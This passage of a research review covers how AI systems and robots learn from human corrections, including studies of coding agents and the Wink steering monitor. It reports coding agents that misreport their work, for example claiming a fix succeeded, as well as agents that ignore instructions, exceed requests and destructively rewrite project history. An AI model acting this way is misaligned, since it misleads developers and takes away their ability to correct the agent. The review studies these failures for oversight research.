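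More questions would not necessarily be better. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) and to collect diagnostic information such as test results (21%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic did not measure how many of the questions were necessary, or how often Claude should have asked and didn't.

### How agents diverge from developers

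Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what developers objected to. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. About 28% of the sessions came from an early release of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the agent departed from the developer's instructions or intentions and the developer objected. A second pass discarded almost half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and accepted 93%.

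The table shows what went wrong, separately for agents built into a code editor and agents run from the command line. An episode can appear in more than one row.

| Problem | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
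| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran commands incorrectly | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

In the largest group, the agent received an instruction and did not follow it. One developer asked for a minimal database change, and the agent turned it into a full migration. Others told an agent to stop asking for confirmation, repeated the instruction, and still got the same question. Developers more often contributed to misreadings, leaving out something important in 44% of them, such as whether "pagination" meant numbered pages or endless scrolling.

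Misreported work is especially hard to supervise because it hides the need for a correction. The agent says a feature works or the tests have passed, and the developer finds out otherwise by trying it. In one SWE-chat session, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the same fault. A user who could not or did not test the result would have had no reason to object.

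In most episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking the build. In 11 episodes, or 0.07%, the damage was hard to reverse. In one of these, the agent rewrote the project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. Damage by command-line agents was more likely than damage by editor agents to affect the wider project or outside systems, probably because people use command-line agents for tasks such as publishing a website.

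The conversation showed how an episode was resolved in only 9.3% of cases. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. These figures are weak evidence of how well agents correct themselves in general, because the data omit mistakes that agents fix before anyone objects. They also omit mistakes that developers quietly repair by hand.

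Problems often returned in the next session. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Incorrectly run commands were particularly persistent, recurring about four times as often as chance would predict among pairs of consecutive sessions that both had problems. A correction in a conversation doesn't change the model, so a new session can start with the same wrong assumption about how to run the tests. But some projects are harder for agents than others, which would produce the same pattern even if every correction lasted.

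The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of episodes in which agents broke instructions or misreported their work grew, while the share involving faulty code or wrong diagnoses shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests, but that it is harder to measure whether an agent respected a developer's wishes or described its work honestly.

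How a troubled session ends also varies with the user's expertise. In Anthropic's study of expertise, 60% of troubled sessions with novices at the task ended in at least partial success, compared with about 80% for users with at least intermediate skill. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, and everyone else in 5% to 7%. But a model judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

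### Writing code together or leaving it to the agent

SWE-chat also records who wrote each line of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues divide the sessions into three groups. In human-only sessions, the agent wrote none of the committed code but may have explained or debugged it. In collaborative sessions, the human and the agent each wrote some. In vibe coding sessions, the agent wrote at least 99%.

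| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent-written lines that reached the commit | None | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 min | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Collaboration looks cheaper and faster than vibe coding, and about three times as safe. But the sessions were not randomly assigned to the groups, so these figures cannot show that a developer would get better results by writing more of the code herself. For example, a developer may leave a weekend prototype entirely to the agent but work closely with it on code that handles payments. The statistical analysis of cost adjusts for the type of request and project, but task difficulty and developer skill could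 still differ between the groups.

The groups also depend on how the session went. If a developer delegates a whole task, finds a security flaw in the result and rewrites more than 1% of the lines by hand to fix it, the session counts as collaborative. The vibe coding group contains the sessions in which nobody made such a repair, whether because the code was good or because nobody checked it. Baumann and colleagues point out that the larger share of agent-written lines that reached the commit could likewise reflect either good code or a lack of checking.

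Part of the cost advantage arises because the cost covers only the use of the model, while the committed lines include those the developer typed. If the agent writes 50 lines for $1 and the developer adds another 50, the cost is $1 per 100 lines, rather than the $2 per 100 it would be if only the agent's lines were counted. The session times also leave out any coding the developer did before or after the session.

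The security figures come from an automatic scanner. A third of its findings were build scripts that referred to outside components by a version label someone could later change. This is a real weakness, but a group of sessions with more build scripts would score worse even if the rest of its code were equally safe.

The dataset leaves out sessions whose work the developer abandoned entirely, because the logging tool saves a session only with a commit. The recorded sessions had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and deserved a rating of zero, the average would be 58.6. An experiment that randomly assigned developers either to review and edit the agent's work or only to delegate could separate the effect of their corrections from the effect of the choice of task.

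### Automatic course correction

Many of the corrections in these sessions are repetitive, so they might be automated. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents and automatically sends them steering messages. The researchers first used language models to check about 42,800 agent runs for three kinds of misbehaviour: departing from the user's instructions, getting stuck in loops, and repeatedly failing to use a tool. They found at least one of these in 29% of the runs.

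Wink works alongside the agent as follows:

1. At fixed intervals, every five steps in one test, it sends the record of the run so far to a second language model.
2. This observer decides whether the agent is misbehaving and, if so, in which way.
3. Meanwhile, the agent carries on, so the check does not slow it down.
4. When the observer has found a problem, Wink writes a short instruction and adds it to the conversation after the agent's current action. The user doesn't see it.

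In one run, a user asked for a code review with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent began reading the code itself. Wink told the agent to use the tool, and it did.

The agent stopped the misbehaviour and made progress in 90.9% of runs with a single intervention and 79.1% of runs with several. These figures overstate the effect of intervening because they do not account for how often the agent would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes recovered before a delayed instruction arrived.

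A 15-day randomised test gives a better measure. In the half of traffic with Wink switched on, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, agents used 5.3% fewer tokens, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. These reductions are statistically significant but small compared with a recovery rate of 90%. Either many agents recover without help, or Wink does not detect most of what engineers correct. The reported results do not show whether the finished code was any better.

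Recovery failed most often because the agent ignored the instruction, which accounted for 37% of the failures that the researchers examined. Sometimes an instruction made the agent stop and consult the user, which can be the right response to a misunderstanding but adds to the user's work. A system like this can remind an agent of what the user said, but it cannot supply a preference that the user has not yet expressed.

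### Learning from the next message

The corrections described so far affect only the current session. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use people's follow-up messages to retrain the model, without asking anyone for labels. Their method relies on the model often being able to identify what was wrong with an answer after reading the user's reply.

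Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. The method shows the model x and o together and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its old answer. The advantage of token i is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)]

Aᵢ is positive if the user's message makes the token more likely and negative if the message makes it less likely. Training then updates the model as in COACH, with Aᵢ in place of the trainer's score.

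In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she asked for one word. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.05 (these numbers are invented). The advantages are then +0.34 and −2.48, so the model learns to keep "YES" and stop there. The model assigns credit to each token without the user having to mark any words. If she had changed the subject instead of complaining, the advantages would have been close to zero.

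Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on about 14,000 real chatbot conversations, chosen because users had given some kind of feedback. The table shows results for one of these models, Qwen3-8B, and for the same model trained on an equal number of conversations picked at random.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
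| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding prompts (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |

The gains are modest, but the data cost nothing extra to collect. They come from learning from the follow-up messages rather than imitating the answers in the conversations, most of which older models had written. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, this raised the helpfulness score from 37.9 to 46.1, whereas training it to copy the answers lowered the score to 18.9. The method cannot tell a reasonable complaint from an attempt to push the model towards harmful behaviour, so the researchers warn that it needs other safeguards.

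The method was tested on chat, not on agents. Users send coding agents plenty of follow-up messages, but one message may refer to any of dozens of actions, and developers who repair the code themselves leave no message to learn from. Users also change their minds. In GitHub's example, the user first asks for sessions and then for tokens. Training on that exchange would probably make the model less likely to use sessions the next time someone asks for them, even though the agent did what the user asked.

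## Inferring what a correction means

Learning methods can interpret the same correction differently. HG-DAgger copies it as the right action, coactive learning treats it only as better than the robot's proposal, and RECAP always counts it as good. Each interpretation depends on an assumption about what the person wanted, what else she could have done, and how reliably she acts on her wishes. When researchers write that assumption as a probability model, they can calculate how much evidence a correction provides and see what happens if the assumption is false.

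### Corrections as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback with one model. A person picks an option c from a set C, and each option corresponds to a path ψ(c) that the robot could take. If r is the reward function she has in mind, she picks c with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum covers every option c′ in the set. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always chooses the best.

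The simplest choice set for a correction has two options, the robot's original path and the corrected one. Suppose the person has either goal A or goal B, both equally likely at first, and β = 1. Under goal A, the corrected path scores 3 and the original scores 2. Under goal B, the scores are reversed. Someone with goal A makes this correction with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or about 0.73, and someone with goal B makes it with probability 0.27. One correction therefore raises the belief in A from 50% to 73%, and a second, independent one raises it to 88%.

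Two corrections from the same person are often not independent. If a bad camera angle makes her misjudge a distance twice, the second correction adds little information, but the formula gives it full weight.

The set of options matters as much as β. Suppose the person could just as easily have chosen a third path that scores 5 under goal A and 2 under goal B. Someone with goal A would usually have picked that path, so the original correction now counts against A and lowers the belief in it to 35%. A system misinterprets a correction if it compares it with paths the person never considered or could not produce.

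The model also covers less obvious feedback. A person at an off switch can press it or do nothing, and pressing it corresponds to a path on which the robot stays where it is. When a person gives praise or blame, she is comparing the robot's path with the one she expected, much as in COACH. The kind of feedback she chooses is also informative, since someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, it may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

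### What silence means

A person can also choose not to correct the robot. If the person in the example leaves the original path alone, the belief in A falls to 27%, assuming that she was watching and that a correction would have taken her no effort. In practice, an uncorrected step may be good, tolerable or unseen. The table shows how the conclusions change with the assumptions, starting from even odds.

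| Assumption | Belief in A after a correction | Belief in A after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, β = 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Less reliable person, β = 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Correcting costs effort worth 1 point | 81% | 36% |
| Person looks away half the time | 73% | 42% |

Because correcting a step takes effort, a person is unlikely to do it over a trivial error. This makes a correction stronger evidence that something was wrong, but it makes the lack of one weaker evidence that the step was right, since the person may have let a small error pass. The person may also have missed an error, which weakens only the evidence from uncorrected steps. A method that treats every uncorrected step as approved assumes that the person noticed every error and would have corrected even a minor one.

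### Constraints from the timing of takeovers

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, make a weaker assumption about silence, namely that the uncorrected behaviour was good enough. Their method, EIL, learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action in each situation, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Each takeover sorts the recorded steps into three groups, and each group puts a constraint on the cost:

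- Robot steps well before the takeover were good enough, so Q(s, a) ≤ B, where B is a fixed threshold.
- Robot steps just before it were bad, so Q(s, a) > B.
- During the takeover, the person's action must cost less than any alternative in the same situation.

Training penalises each violation by its size. With B = 0, for example, a good-enough step with a cost of 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3, and one with a cost of −2 adds nothing. The method therefore only has to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, not rank the acceptable ones. In principle, it can learn from an emergency stop button alone, without replacement actions.

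Spencer and colleagues use a constructed example to show a weakness of HG-DAgger, which discards the robot's own steps. In the example, a policy takes a wrong turn every time and then copies the human recovery perfectly. Its actions match all the recorded human actions, so HG-DAgger has nothing to correct, even though the person has to take over in every attempt. EIL, by contrast, labels the wrong turn as bad.

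EIL was tested on a real one-tenth-scale car with a human supervisor. The last 15 steps before each takeover were marked as bad because the car planned 15 steps ahead. To learn a sharp right turn without collisions, EIL needed 311 steps of human control and HG-DAgger needed 223. However, EIL's final steering was 38% less jerky and close to the human's. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, so it also drove abruptly when nothing was wrong.

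The fixed window is a crude form of credit assignment. It works for a car drifting towards a wall, but it would miss a much earlier mistake, such as the espresso robot's bad grasp.

### Modelling the decision to take over

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models a person's decision to take over, which EIL does not explain. In the paper's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person steps in only if she expects the robot to hit the jar, and she is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. She has to decide before she sees the robot's next action, so her decision depends on her mental model of the robot.

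In MILE, the probability of a takeover in situation s is the average, over the actions a that she might take, of

Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̂(s) − c)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of her action, Q̂(s) is the value she expects from the robot's next action, and c is the effort of taking over. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the result into the probability that she takes over. If her action is worth 3 and c is 1, she takes over half the time when she expects 2 from the robot and 98% of the time when she expects 0.

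The learning system is not given these values. But MILE assumes that she chooses actions by the same exponential rule as in reward-rational choice, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. The formula can then be written with two policies, hers and the one she expects from the robot. MILE trains a neural network for each, so that together they predict when she took over and what she did. The network for her policy becomes the robot's new policy. Steps she did not correct also affect its training, because she would probably have taken over if she had expected the robot to do something much worse than she would.

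MILE matched or beat five other methods on four simulated tasks, but the simulated people used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in. This favours the method, so the tests with real people are more informative. A robot arm that at first could not fit a block through a matching hole succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three corrected attempts each. In a separate study with ten people, MILE predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network classifier.

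Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their formula considers only the current situation, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. The eight people that Teegavarapu and colleagues studied did seem to judge the robot over a longer period. At the moment of a takeover, the robot's action was no worse, relative to the best one, than at other times. What set takeovers apart was that the robot had stopped making progress. The researchers therefore simulate a person who takes over with one probability if

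V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

and with another probability otherwise. The left side is the progress over the last k steps, and δ is the least progress she accepts.

With this simulated person, six learning methods ranked in the same order as with real people. Simulated people who reacted to single bad actions, or took over at random, produced rankings that matched the human one less closely. The comparison covered only six methods, and the researchers tuned k and δ on human data. Still, the result gives a reason to distrust comparisons that use simulated people, since an unrealistic rule for when they step in can change which method ranks first.

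The timing of a correction can also reveal what the person wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) trains a model to predict when someone would correct a robot arm if she had a particular goal. The model uses the arm's whole path so far, including its distance from the goal and how directly it is moving there. If every goal is equally likely at first, the probability of a goal given the time of the correction is proportional to the probability of that time given the goal. Combining the timing with the first direction of the person's movement helped identify her goal early. Once she had let go of the arm, its final position already showed the goal well, and timing added little precision.

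### Late reactions

A late takeover shows how to escape a dangerous situation but not how to avoid it. Late takeovers also undermine EIL, because the steps it marks as good enough may include the original mistake. Marking more steps as bad would penalise many sound ones.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, ask the person how late she was. People are poor at estimating a delay in seconds, so the method, LfDI, uses four levels:

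1. The agent has made a minor mistake.
2. It will crash within ten steps or has made another significant mistake.
3. It will fail unless someone intervenes immediately.
4. It has already crashed, or the takeover came too late.

The person can supply these labels after the session. LfDI then compares short segments of behaviour. A segment that led to a takeover must have a higher total cost than an uncorrected one, provided the person was at least as tolerant during the segment she corrected as during the one she didn't. For example, a level 3 takeover ranks as worse than behaviour she left alone at level 2. A level 1 takeover can't be ranked against behaviour she left alone at level 3, because that behaviour may have been worse.

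LfDI uses these comparisons to learn a cost for each step. To keep the costs realistic, it also adds random noise to the person's actions and trains the model to assign a cost equal to the size of the noise. The final policy imitates the person where she was in control and avoids high-cost actions everywhere else.

People supervised the agents in three simulated driving tasks. The table shows how often the trained agents crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

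| Method | Motorway | Roundabout | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |

The motorway result required more than 2,200 takeovers. LfDI also used delay labels and extra unsupervised attempts, which HG-DAgger cannot use. LfDI's failure rate on the motorway was 50% without the extra attempts and 58% with imprecise delay labels, both still well below 85%. The delays were partly staged, since the researchers asked people to become more tolerant as the agent improved, but people also reacted late unintentionally.

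The most direct evidence that late corrections harm learning comes from an experiment with a simulated expert. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger to control a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of data with short, medium and long delays. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones.

### Inconsistent timing

The delay before a person steps in can vary, which makes it harder to subtract than a constant delay. To measure this variation, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators videos of 100 failed robot attempts. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is long enough for a robot arm to complete a grasp.

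Under RLIF, the same action may earn a penalty one time and not the next. The critic in GAINS learns a range of possible returns for each action, rather than only the average as an ordinary critic does. When the robot practises, it samples several actions from its policy and picks the one with the highest average return over the worse part of its range.

Suppose one action returns 10 in six attempts out of ten and −1 in the four where the operator steps in, for an average of 5.6. Another action always returns 5. If the robot ignores the best 30% of outcomes, the first action averages only 3.7, so the robot picks the second. It avoids actions that sometimes alarm the operator, even if they often work.

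On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and plugging in a USB stick, GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes, and its successful attempts became faster than human demonstrations. In simulation, people chose when to step in, but trained policies supplied the replacement actions. GAINS reached 94% on arranging boxes, far ahead of RLIF and HIL-SERL, although the policy that supplied the corrections there had been trained with GAINS.

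It is less clear that GAINS works because it handles inconsistency. On the boxes task, success fell by 13.4% without the cautious choice of actions and by 30.7% without a change to the training loss. That change helps the critic learn from rare, large rewards and has little to do with people's timing. A test that varied only how consistent the takeovers were would settle the question.

Spencer and colleagues tested an inconsistent simulated supervisor in a racing game. The program rated similar-looking situations very differently when deciding whether to step in. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. More data cannot fix contradictory labels if the learner cannot identify the reliable ones.

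Another option is to make the person more consistent. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives operators a procedure, based on what its researchers observed while training robots:

1. Take over completely for the first three to five attempts and finish the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly wrong, let it explore until time runs out.
3. If it fails five times in a row, perform the whole of the next attempt.

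The researchers admit that operators cannot follow these rules strictly. Under the second rule, an operator deliberately leaves a failing robot alone, so a lack of intervention no longer implies that the robot is doing well. A method like EIL would therefore record some of the robot's worst behaviour as good enough. The learning method and the instructions to operators have to match.

### Poor replacement actions

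A well-timed correction can still be wrong, or it can be sound but unsuitable for the policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that fully trained policies often preferred different actions from the ones people had shown them, probably because a task had several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A policy that copies both solutions may mix them.

One remedy is to check corrections against a second source of information. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines corrections with a proxy reward, a rough formula for success that a designer can write quickly. For example, a car might earn points for speed and lose them for crashing. The formula leaves things out and people make mistakes, but the formula and the corrections are unlikely to be wrong in the same situations.

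In their method, ICoPro, a person looks at short recordings of the agent and suggests a better action where she sees a mistake. For each suggestion a*, training reduces the margin loss

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where m(a) is 0 for the suggested action and a fixed margin for every other. If the suggested action has a value of 4, the best alternative has a value of 5 and the margin is 1, the loss is 2. It reaches zero once the suggestion leads by the full margin. The agent then trains on the proxy reward with the margin loss still in place. If later rewards contradict a suggestion strongly enough, they can outweigh it.

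Most of the tests used simulated people. In the video game Boxing, the agent scored 61.5 with both corrections and the proxy reward, 25.0 with corrections alone and 2.0 with the proxy reward alone. The program that supplied the corrections scored 66.1. In a driving game and two video games, including Boxing, ICoPro remained robust when less than a quarter of the corrections were random. When half were random, ICoPro could do much better than the program that supplied them.

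Random errors are easier to handle than the repeated mistakes real people make, because random errors tend to cancel out. A small test with human corrections, fewer than 500 per game, gives encouraging evidence that ICoPro can cope with human error. In the driving game, 22% of attempts ended in a crash with ICoPro, compared with 41% for a policy that only imitated the same corrections.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more systematic error. Drivers who dislike their car's automatic speed tend to react late and then overcorrect. Copying their pedal use would reproduce both faults, so the researchers adjust each intervention in two ways before the car learns from it.

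First, the method extends the intervention backwards along the road by half its length, up to three seconds. If a driver accelerates from the 200-metre mark to the 260-metre mark, the adjusted intervention begins at 170 metres. Second, the method averages the driver's speed with the car's. If the car planned to drive at 80 km/h and she drove at 100, it will drive at 90 next time. If she still presses the pedal to reach 100, it will then drive at 95. She can stop correcting whenever the speed suits her, so the car doesn't have to infer her ideal speed from one intervention.

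In a driving simulator, 43 people drove the same country road several times, first with the ordinary system and then with the learning one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. The share of driving time with any kind of intervention fell from 54.68% to 22.97%. That drop overstates the improvement, because the learning system remembered changes to the set speed, which drivers of the ordinary system had to enter again on every drive. Pedal use alone fell from 22.32% to 12.04% of driving time.

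All participants used the ordinary system first, so some of the change may come from practice. The study also had no version that copied the interventions unchanged, so it shows that drivers liked a car that learned from them, but not whether stretching and averaging were the reason. Some drivers pressed a pedal by accident, and the car learned that too, which they found irritating to correct. Six of the 43 preferred the ordinary system overall, and several people said they disliked not knowing why the car had changed its speed.

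### Trust that changes with experience

A supervisor's threshold for stepping in may also change as she gets to know the system. Zhu and colleagues expect people to step in later as a policy improves, because they will trust it to fix its own small mistakes. But Wang and colleagues' study of correction timing cites their earlier finding that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seemed more competent.

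A robot's competence could make people more patient, because they trust it, but it could also raise their standards, as with the virtual dog that earned less praise when participants had seen it do well. Which effect is stronger may depend on the task and on how serious a mistake would be. Designers of a learning system therefore cannot assume that takeovers will become steadily more or less frequent as the policy improves.

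MILE can represent the first effect. In the earlier calculation, the person intervened half the time when she expected a value of 2 from the robot. If growing trust raises her expectation to 2.8 while the robot still delivers 2, she intervenes only 21% of the time. Her decision not to intervene then reflects her trust in the robot more than the robot's behaviour. MILE could allow for this by updating its estimate of her expectations after each round, but it assumes those expectations are accurate, and misplaced trust makes them inaccurate.

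LfDI's labels don't require that assumption, because the person reports her tolerance separately for each takeover. But they do depend on her noticing how tolerant she has become. To test either remedy properly, researchers would need to follow the same people for weeks. The driver study lasted an hour per person and could not show whether interventions would eventually stop.

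## Human effort and how to reduce it

Every correction takes someone's time and attention, which limits how many corrections a system can learn from. Researchers try to reduce this effort by having the system request help only when needed, or by automating the help. Many report large savings, but the size depends on what they count as effort.

### Measuring effort

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
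|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | The share of steps or episodes under human control | Time spent watching |
| Number of takeovers | How often a person steps in | How long each takeover lasts |
| Minutes | How long a person has to be present | How tiring those minutes are |
| Switches of attention | Interruptions to other work | How hard each correction is |
| Reported workload | Answers to a questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, which asks about mental demand and frustration | Effort that people don't notice or remember |

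Suppose a robot trains for 100 minutes and its operator steers it for 15 of them, so the intervention rate is 15%. If she has to decide for herself when to take over, she also has to watch for the other 85 minutes. A method that cut her steering to 5 minutes would lower the intervention rate to 5%, but she would still be busy for all 100 minutes. If the robot alerted her when it needed help, she could do something else in between, even if she steered for 20 minutes in total.

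Being called away from other work has a cost too. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, include it in a formula for the burden on a supervisor:

B = C × (L + I)

C is the number of takeovers per attempt, L is the time lost in switching to human control and back, and I is the number of actions the person performs per takeover. L and I are both in timesteps. If L is 20, ten takeovers of 5 actions each give a burden of 250, while two takeovers of 40 actions each give 120, even though the person performs more actions in total (80 instead of 50). The formula has no term for time spent watching, so it understates the burden of human-gated methods.

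### Finer feedback and workload

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured how demanding different kinds of feedback are. They recruited 144 people online. Each person in one half gave feedback on simulated spacecraft landings in four ways: steering the craft, giving a recorded landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two landings, and using a slider to select the best part of a landing. The other half did similar tasks with image captions.

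Selecting the best part took the longest. People also rated it the most demanding and frustrating, and ranked it last. Steering the craft was among the easiest tasks, even though it allowed far more responses than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Reaction time, a second measure of mental load, gave different results from participants' ratings. During each task, participants pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink, on the theory that people react more slowly when the main task takes up their attention. In the caption tasks, they reacted fastest when selecting part of an image, the task they rated hardest. The researchers suggest that people took longer over hard tasks and so had more chances to notice the circle. The ranking of tasks by workload could therefore depend on which measure a study uses.

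The experiment did not include takeovers, and selecting the best part of a landing differs from finding a mistake. It also did not train a model, so it cannot show whether the more demanding feedback was worth the effort. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) measured learning but not effort. It simulated six types of feedback, used them to train agents in ten environments, and found that diverse types could produce strong reward models. Simulated teachers don't get tired, so these results don't show which type makes the best use of a person's time.

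*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) measured both with 34 people, most with little or no experience developing AI. Each taught a simulated racing car to drive. Half gave only demonstrations, while the others could also type instructions such as "Stay within the grey track". A language model turned the instructions into the policy's structure, such as a target speed that drops when a sharp corner is close, and the demonstrations set the exact numbers.

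Both groups' cars were about equally fast on the training track, but the group with instructions used 44% less demonstration data. Its cars also did better on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and when the researchers disturbed the controls. The two groups found their systems equally easy to use. Sessions with instructions lasted 35.9 minutes on average, compared with 28.5 minutes without. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that needing less data saved time.

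A fair test of coarse against fine feedback would give both the same total human time, including time spent watching, and then compare the trained systems. For text, the experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to this. Marking errors took about as long as comparing whole answers, and judges had no clear preference between the resulting models. For robots, Hoque, Balakrishna and their co-authors roughly matched the number of human actions. In a simulated task, a policy trained on extra demonstrations succeeded 24% of the time, and one trained with HG-DAgger succeeded 57% of the time. But the comparison did not count the time the HG-DAgger operator spent watching.

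Counting the time a person spends watching the robot could change which kind of feedback makes better use of that person's time. In a hypothetical example, each attempt lasts a minute, and checking whether it succeeded takes five seconds. In 100 minutes, one person could either supervise 100 attempts by a single robot, ready to take over, or judge the outcomes of 1,200 attempts by 12 robots. Supervision would be the better choice only if takeovers taught the robot more per attempt than 12 outcome labels do. That seems likely early in training, when nearly every attempt fails, and much less likely once the robot usually succeeds.

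### Letting the robot call for help

In an agent-gated method, the robot decides when to ask for help, so the person doesn't have to watch it. ThriftyDAgger asks in two kinds of situation.

The first is a novel situation, one that the human data did not cover. ThriftyDAgger tests for novelty by measuring how much several copies of the policy disagree, as HG-DAgger does for its warning threshold.

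The second is a risky situation, in which the robot is likely to fail even if it has seen similar ones before, such as when it has to fit a ring over a peg. A critic estimates the discounted probability Q(s, a) that the robot will reach its goal, and the risk is 1 − Q(s, a).

In ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help when either the novelty or the risk of a situation exceeds its threshold. The supervisor sets a budget for how often the robot may ask. With a budget of 1%, ThriftyDAgger sets each threshold so that only 1% of the situations visited so far exceed it. Because the budget applies to novelty and risk separately, the robot can ask at almost twice the budgeted rate. In the test below, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The robot takes back control only when its own action would be close to the human's and the risk has fallen below the median, which makes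 takeovers longer but less frequent.

In the test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier agent-gated methods in which the robot requests help when it predicts that the human's action would differ greatly from its own.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Takeovers per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Success without help after training |
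|---|---|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations only | No takeovers | None | None | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy but needed the most human actions, so whether it saved effort depends on how much effort each switch takes. By the burden formula, it was less of a burden than SafeDAgger if each switch counted as more than about 8 timesteps, and less than HG-DAgger if each counted as more than about 38. Removing either of its checks for requesting help, novelty or risk, reduced success to 49%.

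The researchers then asked ten people to look after three of these simulated robots at once. With the agent-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and did not play.

| Method | Tasks completed by the robots | Card pairs found | Takeovers | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | Did not play | 10.6 | 198 |
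| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 | 234 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 220 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 179 |

The number of human actions differed by less than 10% between HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, but with ThriftyDAgger, people were free for almost half of each 350-timestep session and the robots completed 80% more tasks. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, participants reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. The researchers suspect that HG-DAgger was tiring because three robots are hard to watch at once, and SafeDAgger because it interrupted so often.

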